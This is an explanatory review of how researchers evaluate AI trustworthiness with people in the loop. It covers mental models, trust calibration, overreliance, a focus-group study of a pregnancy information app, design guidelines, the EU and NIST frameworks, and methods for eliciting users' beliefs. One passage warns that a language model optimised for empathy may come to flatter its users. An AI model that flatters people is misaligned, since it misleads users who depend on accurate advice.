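# Evaluating the trustworthiness of AI with people in the loop: mental models, trust and joint human–AI performance

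## What does it mean to evaluate AI trustworthiness with people in the loop?

Evaluating AI with people in the loop means testing an AI system together with the people who use it, not just its outputs. The field draws on cognitive psychology, human–computer interaction, and human factors engineering, whose practitioners studied pilots and plant operators decades before language models existed. Researchers in the field want to know what users believe about a system, how far they trust it, when they act on its output, and how well the person and the system perform together.

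A person wakes at night with a bad headache and asks a chatbot whether to call an ambulance. The chatbot answers that it is probably a migraine and suggests rest. How good that advice is depends on how often the chatbot gets such cases right, whether it asks about a stiff neck before it answers, and whether the company behind it ever checked it for medical use. The person may know nothing about these factors, which are matters of *trustworthiness*, meaning the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that justify trust in it.

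*Trust* is the person's attitude, here the feeling that the chatbot will help. *Reliance* is the person's behaviour, here going back to bed or phoning for help. Both rest on the person's beliefs about the chatbot, which make up their *mental model* of it. They may believe, for example, that it looks symptoms up in a medical database, or that it would have given a warning if the case were serious.

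The four often differ. Someone who thinks poorly of the chatbot may still follow its advice because the surgery is shut at three in the morning. Someone who trusts it may still call an ambulance because a spouse insists. A third person may be right to go back to bed but do so for a bad reason, such as believing that a doctor reads the replies. A test that records only whether the chatbot's answer was correct does not capture these differences.

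### Two senses of "in the loop"

"Human in the loop" has two meanings, and people often confuse them. In human-in-the-loop *evaluation*, people take part in the test. For example, researchers give volunteers a chatbot and record what they decide. In human-in-the-loop *operation*, a person approves or corrects the system's outputs while it is in use, as when a nurse reads each reply before the patient sees it. Liao and Vaughan (2023) use the second meaning in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* when they describe language models that order groceries or book flights "with no human in the loop".

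Testing a system with people does not imply that a person will check its output in use, or the reverse. A company can test a fully automatic booking agent on hundreds of volunteers, and a hospital can have a nurse check the replies of a system that nobody has tested with nurses. The nurse's presence is weak evidence of safety, since a tired nurse may approve wrong replies. Measuring how often that happens requires a test with nurses.

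### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by imitating the world. A person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This is how an engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train before building it. Craik compared the process to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. He also recognized that a model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

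Craik wrote of a "small-scale model" in the head, but he did not use the phrase "mental model" in the chapter that sets out his hypothesis. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird made it the title of a book in 1983. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) describes Johnson-Laird's theory as independent of Craik's. The theory began as an account of how people understand what they read and hear, by building a small model of the situation and drawing conclusions from it. It predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that Jane is looking at the TV, but this does not follow, because the half about Mark could be the true one while Jane kneels without looking at the TV. People picture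 what each half of the sentence asserts and leave out the ways that half could be false.

The version that matters most for AI is about devices. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, separated four things that earlier talk of "models" tended to run together:

- the target system itself, which Norman labels *t*;
- a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which designers, engineers, scientists or teachers invent to be accurate, consistent and complete;
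- the user's mental model, *M(t)*, which grows through use and is usually not accurate;
- the researcher's account of the user's model, *C(M(t))*.

In the headache case, *t* is the chatbot, *C(t)* is roughly the diagram its developers would draw of it, and *M(t)* is how the user thinks it works. A published finding that "users believe the chatbot searches the web" is a *C(M(t))*, a model of the user's mental model, and it can be mistaken, as the user's own model can. Norman concluded that researchers have to observe users. *Elicitation* is any procedure that puts a person's mental model into a form others can examine.

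Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud, and questioned them afterwards. Everyone pressed CLEAR too often. One calculator did need clearing between problems, and took two presses to empty all its registers. The other types needed no clearing, but people pressed the key repeatedly on those too. One user refused to use the memory for fear of wiping it by accident. Norman concluded from this and from studies of text editors, cameras and aircraft, some of them quite informal, that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people are bad at "running" them to predict what will happen next, and that people mix up similar devices. Users also keep up rituals they know are unnecessary.

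Norman did not think rituals such as pressing CLEAR three times were stupid. A single rule that works on every calculator takes a few extra keystrokes, but it saves people from having to remember how each machine works. An inaccurate mental model is therefore not always harmful, and evaluators have to examine what the inaccuracy leads people to do. Believing that a chatbot always flags an emergency could do much more harm than wasting a second on extra keystrokes.

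### Knowing how to use it and knowing how it works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of mental model. A *functional* model is knowledge of how to use a system and what it will do, while a *structural* model is knowledge of how and why it works inside. A functional model is enough to operate a computer but is little help when the computer won't turn on.

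Their own experiment used AuPair, a music recommender they built for the purpose, and 62 people completed the five-day study. Everyone learned that AuPair plays music by similar artists and that users can steer it with descriptive words. About half got another 15 minutes of instruction on how it works, including how it uses word statistics to decide which artists are similar and where it finds the descriptions. The participants whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to get the recommender to play what they wanted. This result compares participants by how much they learned, regardless of which tutorial they had, so enthusiasm may explain some of it.

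Some definitions of a mental model exclude functional models. The US National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reserves the term for knowledge of a system's components and internal processes, which a user can "run" in the head to try out an action before taking it. It classifies rote command sequences and general methods for getting tasks done separately. The report also criticizes the use of the term without making clear whose model is meant or what it is a model of. Some four decades later, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) make much the same criticism in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop. They say researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking", and elicit models through methods ranging from interviews to drawings to prediction tests, each with its own assumptions about what a mental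 model is.

A mental model of an AI system is better defined broadly, as a person's internal picture of how the system works *or* behaves, which the person uses to predict it and to decide how to use it. Few chatbot users know much about what happens inside the chatbot, but they all have expectations about what it will do and act on those expectations. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, instructions, explanations and experience shape the mental model, which then shapes how well the user performs and how far the user trusts and relies on the system.

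### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust does not apply when nothing is at stake or the person does not depend on the agent.

When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition of trust came from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who treated it as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Others defined it as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See separate these definitions using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude and reliance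 as the behaviour. A researcher who defines trust as reliance will attribute to trust the effects of everything else that influences reliance, including workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

The gap between attitude and behaviour can be large. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%). This result comes from one condition of one study, with automation whose reliability stayed constant, but it should still discourage anyone from predicting what people will do from a questionnaire about their general attitude.

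Lee and See identify three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers made it). The person with the headache might trust the chatbot because it was right about a rash last month, because it asked sensible questions, or because a hospital provides it. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

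*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can actually do. Lee and See plot trust against capability. The two match on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person who is equally comfortable with a system that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot to draft letters but not to judge headaches has high functional specificity, which is probably what matters most for a system with uneven abilities.

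Their graph labels the capability axis "trustworthiness", which is too narrow a definition here. Their own account of purpose suggests a broader one, since they argue that a machine has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. A chatbot could be excellent at triage while its owner sells users' symptoms to advertisers. A user might have well-calibrated trust in its medical ability and still be wrong to trust it with the question. Trustworthiness therefore has to cover the people who run the system too, and calibration measures only the part that concerns ability.

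### How reliance goes wrong

The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the first case to illustrate misuse of automation and the second to illustrate disuse, two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997).

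Three of the paper's four terms describe failures. The other, *use*, is neutral and means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and a common cause is frequent false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers automate a function, and managers install the automation, without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who must work with it and are left with the tasks the machine doesn't do.

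*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), an account of why people respond so differently to chatbots, also counts three failures, but it traces all of them to miscalibrated trust. That explanation does not fit abuse, because a manager who replaces a nurse's phone line with a chatbot to save money may trust the chatbot no more than it deserves. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so some of what looks like a user's bad judgement starts with someone else's decision. This is one reason to look at the whole *socio-technical system*, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and organisation around it, rather than just the user and the screen.

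Research on AI advice mostly uses plainer terms. *Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong.

### Why chatbots strain these ideas

Norman's calculators did the same thing every time, so once a user worked out what the CLEAR key did, that knowledge stayed true for the life of the machine. Liao and Vaughan list the ways in which language models differ. They take on an open-ended range of tasks, and even their makers cannot fully anticipate what they can do. The same prompt can produce different answers. Providers update them without explaining what changed. A product may also combine several models with a search engine and filters, so changing any part alters how the whole product behaves. Liao and Vaughan were writing in 2023, about models such as GPT-4, but most of their list concerns how companies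 build and serve models, and little of it depends on the models being weak.

A deeper problem is that Norman's scheme assumes somebody holds a good conceptual model of the system, *C(t)*. Engineers have one for a calculator, but nobody has one for a large language model if a good conceptual model must be accurate and complete. Liao and Vaughan point out that even experts do not fully understand the architecture, and that no technique gives a complete picture of what knowledge a model contains or how it reaches an answer. Designers can still correct particular mistakes, but they cannot give users a complete account of the system.

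Specific mistaken beliefs about an AI system can cause harm, more so now that these systems act on a user's behalf. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. It is natural to carry this belief over from other tools, but if it is wrong, the programmer may send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

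Lee and See thought trust between people differed from trust in machines partly because each person knows that the other is forming a view of them. They cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator, though the same automatic controller did the work in both cases. Participants' decisions to delegate depended on how they thought others saw them only when they believed the other operator was human. A chatbot that talks fluently and remembers earlier conversations does not clearly fit either case. As *The User-In-Context Framework* points out, a system with memory changes over time in response to its user, so the user is forming a picture of something that their own behaviour helps to shape.

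*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) raises the sharpest objection, which is to trust calibration itself. It argues that calibration assumes a known correct answer, something stable to compare trust with, and a fixed set of options and goals. All three assumptions hold when a hiker asks which path is shortest, but they don't hold for many of the decisions people now bring to AI.

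The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Doctors can usually agree on whether a headache needs an ambulance, at least well enough to mark an answer right or wrong, so calibration still means something there. The demand for stability is harder to meet, because a provider may change the model after the study, so any calibration result applies only to a particular version at a particular date. The objection looks correct when somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, because there is no answer key, the person's goals may shift during the conversation, and there is no right level of trust against which a researcher could compare the person's own.

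## What do users, designers and society each require of a trustworthy AI system?

Trust calibration covers only a system's ability, but people also want to know who checked the system, who can see what they type, and who is responsible for mistakes. Researchers use interviews, focus groups and surveys to learn what users require. Designers mostly work from published guidelines, which turn lessons from earlier products and studies into rules. Society's requirements come from expert groups, legislatures and opinion polls. These lists overlap a good deal but sometimes contradict each other, and few of the requirements come with a way to tell whether a system meets them.

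### Users: the childbirth study

One in five US adults uses chatbots for medical advice, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. In *Where is this coming from?*, Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026) examined what would make an AI tool worth trusting with questions about pregnancy and birth.

Four focus groups included 24 people who lived within 100 miles of Michigan Medicine, a US health institution. Eleven participants were pregnant or had given birth in the past three years. Four of them had a health background and met separately from the other seven. The third group had five clinicians, and the fourth had eight health workers such as doulas, who support people through pregnancy and birth but are not their doctor or midwife. Each group met over Zoom for 90 minutes and discussed the same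 topics in the same order: where people get information, how well the clinic's messaging portal works, what misinformation they have come across, and an AI tool.

The tool was a *design probe*, a deliberately simple design that researchers show people to learn what they would object to or change. Every group saw the same picture of an app that matches a question to documents verified by clinicians. If the app finds no match, it declines to answer and offers to forward the question to the user's clinician. Nobody used a working version. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, merged the labels into themes and settled disagreements by discussion.

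Participants wanted facts, but also reassurance and stories from others like them. One found Reddit useful for obscure questions. They checked information in different ways. One trusted their provider to keep up with research, while another thought hospitals take far too long to change. Health workers recommended BRAIN, a set of prompts for questioning a proposed treatment (benefits, risks, alternatives, intuition, and doing nothing).

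Participants raised the other two themes in response to the picture of the app. Every group asked who had validated the answers, when, and what would happen if one was wrong. Participants also worried about privacy, and one feared that an innocent question could get a patient flagged for something illegal. They wanted the app to suit already overloaded clinics by helping patients write clearer messages and telling them what to do while they wait. Balloli and colleagues' central conclusion is that "trustworthiness must be inspectable and not asserted".

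From the discussion of the app they derive four things that evaluations of such tools should measure and mostly don't:

- *Abstention quality*: when the tool refuses to answer, it offers a constructive alternative.
- *Trust calibration*: users understand what the tool covers and how uncertain it is, and don't over-rely on it.
- *Self-advocacy*: users come away able to ask clearer questions, say what they want, and deal with their clinicians.
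- *Affective impact*: the tool reassures people and makes them feel normal without unduly persuading them.

The paper does not attach a measure to any of these. Self-advocacy looks feasible to measure, since midwives could score the questions that patients bring to an appointment without knowing which patients had used the tool. Emotional effect is harder to measure. An answer that calms somebody with a dangerous symptom is worse than one that alarms them, so someone would also have to judge whether the reassurance was warranted. Balloli and colleagues similarly warn that developers who optimise a language model directly for empathy or personal preferences may get one that flatters its users.

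The study is good evidence that these concerns exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. All the participants came from one part of one US state. A single participant supplied the quotations about unequal treatment of Black and Brown patients, slow-changing hospitals and old-fashioned doctors, so it is unclear how many others shared that distrust. Some of the design recommendations came directly from participants, including the BRAIN prompts and a way to report errors and get confirmation of a fix. Others, such as labels for topics on which medical guidance keeps changing, are the researchers' interpretation.

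Surveys can reach many more people, but the answers are less detailed. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system had the most support, at 86%, and assurance by an independent third party had the least, at 74%. Support for monitoring of accuracy, staff training, human override, laws, international standards and clear accountability ranged from 82% to 84%.

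We can infer little about priorities from scores this close together, because respondents could agree with every item without having to choose between them. The highest-scoring item fits the childbirth study, where privacy affected whether people would ask a question at all. The lowest-scoring item fits less well, since the focus groups often asked who had validated the answers. Perhaps people care more about a named expert checking the content than about an audit firm certifying the company, but the survey did not ask about this.

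### Designers: rules an evaluator can check

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 recommendations from company guidance, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines. They dropped "build trust" because they considered it too vague to design for directly. They wrote each guideline as an action, in roughly three to ten words, starting with a verb and containing no conjunction, so that a designer could tell whether an interface followed it.

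The guidelines are grouped by stage of use. At the start, the designer should make clear what the system can do and how well. During use, the system should show information relevant to the task and avoid reinforcing social biases. When the system gets something wrong, the user should be able to dismiss or correct it easily and find out why it happened. Over time, the system should learn from the user's behaviour, offer overall controls and announce changes.

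Amershi and colleagues tested the list with an adapted form of *heuristic evaluation*, in which experts check where an interface follows or breaks a set of rules. They had 49 practitioners evaluate features of 20 popular products, including music recommenders, route planners, voice assistants and email filters. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product applied a guideline and 277 where it violated one, plus 89 neutral cases and 106 where they thought the guideline did not apply. The guideline on explaining why the system acted was among the most often violated. For example, one practitioner looking at a shopping site had no idea why it was showing a particular product.

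People were told to look for examples of both kinds, so these counts are not compliance rates. They do show that experts can use the list, although two people could disagree about the same kind of product. One saw no possible bias in a navigation app, while another noticed that it treated every walker as healthy. Some guidelines, such as updating cautiously, were hard to judge in a single session. The study did not measure whether users of a product that followed the guidelines understood it better or made better decisions with it. In a later webinar, Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, two of the researchers presented tools for applying the list, including a workbook for planning and a playbook that generates scenarios.

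Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) gives more detailed advice on wording in its *People + AI Guidebook*. The chapter on mental models offers a template for introducing a product, in which the designer fills in what the product is, how it helps, what it can't do yet, how it will change, and what the user can do to improve it. For the headache chatbot, the line about limits might read, "Right now, it's not able to rule out an emergency." The chapter also warns against presenting a product as human-like. People who hear "automatic photo tagging" expect the app to tag photos as a person would, and are surprised when it misses a friend photographed from behind.

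An evaluator can check much of this by reading the opening screens, including whether the product states its main limitation the first time somebody uses it. The evaluator can also check whether the user can still finish the task by hand when the AI fails. Google PAIR also suggests a quick study with people who have used the product before but not in the past month or so, to see what reminders they need. Its recommendations draw partly on dozens of Google user studies whose details are proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

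The guidebook's aims are also partly commercial. It recommends telling users that the product learns from feedback, so that they find its failures "more forgivable" and help to fix them. That is reasonable for a music app, but a patient who forgives a medical chatbot for missing a warning sign has been persuaded to keep trusting it just when they should trust it less.

### Society: principles, law and public opinion

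In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Both documents are voluntary. The two lists match fairly closely, as the table shows. The details in its left-hand column follow the summary in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025).

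| EU expert group (2019) | Nearest NIST characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight, including fundamental rights | None of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety, including security, accuracy and a fallback plan | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency: traceability, explainability and communication | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
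| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Environmental and societal well-being | None of its own |
| Accountability, including audits and redress | Accountable and transparent |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that improving one characteristic may weaken another. It also separates three ideas that people often merge. Transparency shows what happened in a system, explainability shows how the system reached a decision, and interpretability shows why it reached that decision and what the decision means for the user.

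In 2020, the EU group followed its guidelines with an assessment list, which turns the seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The transparency questions include whether the organisation has told users about the system's limitations and error rates, and whether it surveys them about their understanding of the system's decisions.

Researchers have studied some of the seven requirements more than others. Belosevic screened 1,781 papers from 2022 to mid-2025 and kept 60 that tested ways for users to control how trustworthy a language model system is. These papers overrepresented accuracy, transparency and reliability, probably because they are easier to measure, for instance by adding a confidence score to the screen. The papers underrepresented environmental and societal well-being, since studying them takes years and involves many people.

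The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee them understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and to override or stop the system. Providers owe this duty to overseers, such as a nurse who supervises a triage system, and not to a patient who asks a general chatbot about a headache at home.

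Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Article 14 is in section 2 of the Act's third chapter (European Commission, *Article 14*), and the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of that chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

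It is unclear how to verify that an overseer is "aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the challenge of defining when overseers recognise the bias or understand a system's limits well enough. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a nurse 30 seconds per case may contribute more to over-reliance than the provider does. Even an overseer who is aware of the bias may miss errors.

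In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% of people said AI needs regulation and 43% thought existing safeguards were adequate. But 83% did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most people judged the safeguards without knowing of any specific rules. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was the belief that safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations that use AI (coefficient 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits and -0.08 for perceived risks). Gillespie and colleagues interpret this to mean that institutions drive trust. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already trust AI may assume that somebody is overseeing it.

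Americans are more pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Two thirds had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. A later June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

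Some of this is about politics more than AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Legislators can learn from polls like these that people want control over AI, but the polls are a poor guide to which controls would work.

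### Transparency, from principle to pass mark

Suppose a hospital wants to buy the app that Balloli and colleagues showed their focus groups, and wants proof that it is transparent. Transparency then has to be defined as a task that a person can succeed or fail at.

| Step | For the childbirth app |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency |
| Requirement | Users know where an answer came from and what the app can't do |
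| Design rule | Show the reviewer and review date with every answer; state the main limitation at first use |
| Test | 200 people like the intended users try to find the reviewer and date of an answer within a minute. They then describe heavy bleeding to the app, which declines to answer, and say what they would do next |
| Pass mark | At least 180 find both facts, and no more than 4 say they would wait for a reply |

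If exactly 180 of the 200 succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%, so the hospital can be fairly sure that at least 85% of similar users would succeed. The pass mark for the bleeding question is stricter because a mistake there could kill someone. If 5% of all users would wait, only about 3% of samples of 200 would contain four or fewer of them, so a pass is decent evidence that the true figure is below 5%.

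The right thresholds depend on how much harm each mistake does and on what patients would do without the app, so the hospital can't justify 85% and 5% by statistics alone. It should set the numbers before it sees any results. It should also ask the bleeding question of a second group that hasn't seen the app's introduction. If that group does equally well, the introduction didn't help people answer the question. The hospital should test again if the app's wording or model changes.

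The designer's check and the user test can give different results. An expert who finds the sentence "This app can't assess emergencies" on the opening screen will record that the app makes its limits clear. But if 30 of the 200 people skip that screen and then say they would wait for a reply, the app fails the user test. That test only shows what people say they would do, so the hospital would have to follow real patients to learn what they actually do.

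In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) argues that the whole socio-technical system should provide transparency, including colleagues who can explain what the AI did. On this view, the hospital should test not only the app but also whether a patient who rings the ward can reach a midwife who knows why the app refused to answer. This is a good point, though the extra check makes the test more expensive.

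### Where the requirements conflict

Privacy and personalisation conflict most directly. Amershi and colleagues tell designers to make systems remember recent interactions and learn from behaviour over time, and Google PAIR recommends collecting feedback from what people do as well as what they say. Participants in the childbirth study wanted minimal data collection because they feared what a doctor or child protection services might do with their questions. Amershi and colleagues' 18 guidelines include overall controls over what a system monitors, which would help, but products often broke that rule. Auditors also need records to trace what went wrong, but some patients don't want a record of their questions about pregnancy to exist.

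Google PAIR and the focus groups also differ on how much to explain. PAIR advises designers to "explain the benefit, not the technology", since technical detail can bore or intimidate people. The focus groups wanted names, dates and a history of changes. These positions are partly compatible, because a reviewer's name is not technical detail and PAIR's guidebook allows for more information on request. But a designer who follows the guidebook will tend to show the reviewer's name only when the user taps for more, while a patient who distrusts the hospital wants to see it from the start.

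Users disagree about refusals. Some of Balloli and colleagues' participants wanted the app to hold back firmly when unsure, while others wanted it to provide something in the meantime. Clinicians also have a stake, since each question the app forwards adds to someone's inbox. Some of the published guidelines that Herrmann compares call for accurate and correct output, while others call for several imperfect options from which the user can choose.

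The hardest conflict is over who counts as an authority. Labelling an answer as clinician-approved can make it more credible to one patient and less credible to another. Balloli and colleagues respond by offering several ways to check an answer, including official guidelines, a clinician, and public discussion by trusted members of the community. This is reasonable for diet in pregnancy, where clinical guidance may be limited or vary between cultures. On vaccine safety, where they acknowledge a clear clinical consensus, the app can change how it explains the evidence but should not change its answer to suit the user's preferred authority.

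### Do checklists measure anything?

A common objection to lists like these is that they record intentions. An organisation that fills in the EU assessment list is assessing itself, and it can truthfully answer that it told users about the error rate even if the figure is on a page nobody opens. Similarly, a provider may meet the awareness duty in Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual. An organisation can therefore satisfy every item while patients misread the app and nurses approve whatever it suggests.

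Defenders of checklists can reply that some requirements concern whether a procedure exists, such as a way for patients to report a wrong answer, and that a yes-or-no question is the right way to check. A checklist also requires someone to sign a statement that an auditor can test later. And a trial of 200 people will usually miss rare disasters, so the precautions may be all that evaluators can inspect before release.

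The reply works for redress, fallback plans and named responsibilities, but not for items about what people understand, because an organisation can't know whether users have understood something until it asks them. The EU list partly covers this with its question about surveying users, but a developer can answer yes and ignore the results. The AI Act could go further. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay to the high-risk rules gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. If those standards require only documents, a provider will be able to comply with Article 14 without testing its system on an overseer.

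## How can researchers find out what a user believes about an AI system?

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods for finding out what users believe about an AI system into four families: researcher-led talk, such as interviews; participant-led talk, such as thinking aloud; structured judgements, such as prediction tests; and artefacts, such as drawings. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so a person may seem to understand a system in an interview but fail a prediction test on it.

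### Interviews and open questions

In an interview, the researcher asks the user how a system works, what it can see or why it did something odd, and follows up on the answers. Researchers can also ask these questions in a written survey with open-ended answers, but without following up. They then *code* the answers, which means labelling each passage by the belief it expresses. Some researchers develop the labels as they read the answers. Others start from a list of facts about the system and mark each one as present, missing or wrong in the user's account.

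Two people often label the same passages separately to check that the labels are consistent. Some of their agreement will be luck, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for. Suppose they each judge whether 100 passages express the belief that a chatbot searches the web. Each says yes to half of the passages, and they agree on 85. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so they reached 35 of the other 50 possible agreements, which gives a kappa of 0.70. A high kappa means that two people can apply the label consistently, but the participants may not have held the belief before anyone asked.

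*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) used interviews to follow mental models over six weeks. The researchers built a system that estimated whether a manager could be interrupted, and installed it in a university's human resources department. For three months beforehand, it asked four managers once an hour how interruptible they were. The software learned to predict their answers from signals such as typing, open computer windows and sound in the room. A screen outside each manager's office then showed the estimate as a colour between red and green. The researchers held a series of five 30- to 60-minute interviews with eight people who worked for these managers, and compared their accounts with how the system worked.

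The staff were used to judging whether a manager was free by looking at the office door and listening for talking. The system could detect talking but not the door. By the end of the study, participants had corrected many of their early mistakes about what the system could sense. Their broader beliefs about how it turned those signals into an estimate hardly changed, even when they were wrong and the evidence contradicted them. Several people described something like simple machine learning, although none had a technical background.

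Tullio and colleagues also tested whether explanations help. Screens in one building listed up to three signals behind each estimate, such as "talking detected", while those in the other showed only the colour. The researchers concluded that such simple feedback may not speed up learning. But with about four staff in each building, the study could have missed even a large benefit.

The researchers stopped the software from learning once they had installed it, so that they could compare people's beliefs with a fixed system. Anyone who studies a commercial chatbot for six weeks may not have that option, because the provider can change the model during the study.

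Interviews rely on people being able to put their mental models into words, and many can't. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study of people who use chatbots for news, found that participants lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and generate language. Tullio and colleagues cite earlier work by Borgman, in which users of an information retrieval system found it easier to describe how to complete a task than to describe the system. Interviewers can also influence the answers by supplying a word like "database", which participants may then repeat.

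Counts of what people mention can also understate what they know. *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), by Brachman, Kunde and colleagues, studied 24 people from a large technology company who looked for information with an agentic chatbot, one that can take steps on its own initiative. According to Kenia Sousa's summary, *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 of the 24 talked about search and only 9 mentioned concepts such as large language models. Someone who never says "language model" may still know that the chatbot contains one, so 9 is the minimum number who knew about such concepts. The summary also reports that participants judged answers by simple cues such as length, and were highly confident in some wrong answers.

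### Thinking aloud and teaching back

Think-aloud studies give participants more control over which topics come up. Participants say what they are thinking as they use the system, while a researcher records their words and the screen. Researchers then code the recordings for expectations ("it'll probably ask me for the date"), surprises and explanations. They treat a mental model as something people use during a task, so they can catch beliefs that participants might not think to mention an hour later.

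Asking users to think aloud can miss knowledge that has become automatic. An experienced user who always starts a new chat when changing the subject may not mention doing so, although the habit reflects a belief about the chatbot's memory. Talking also slows people down and may make them think harder than usual. Researchers can ask questions during the task to learn some of what users leave unsaid, but every question directs the user's attention to its subject.

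Thinking aloud is useful for catching a belief as it changes. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Gero et al., 2021) used think-aloud sessions and surveys to study people playing a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI. Players tended to revise their mental models when the AI did something unexpected. Tullio's office workers were much more reluctant to revise theirs. A failed expectation may be easier to notice in a game, since the player sees a wrong guess at once, while someone who reads a door display may never learn whether the manager was really free.

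In *teach-back*, the participant explains the system to someone else, such as an imaginary new colleague. The researcher can code this explanation as they would an interview, or score it against a list of points that a correct explanation would include. Sanchez and colleagues list two studies from 2023 as examples of participant-led talk, one on the voice assistant Alexa and one on 3D modelling by voice.

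In teach-back, a user explains the AI system to someone else, on the assumption that a mental model is a connected account that a person can pass on. Gaps are easy to spot because the explanation stalls where the user doesn't know what happens next. But a user who is good at teaching will cover a gap with something plausible, and a fluent speaker will score better than a hesitant one who understands just as much.

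### Comprehension and prediction tests

The simplest structured judgement is a rating, in which users score from 1 to 7 how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how this system works". A rating takes seconds to collect, but it measures how well people feel they understand the system. Researchers need questions with right answers to measure what people actually understand.

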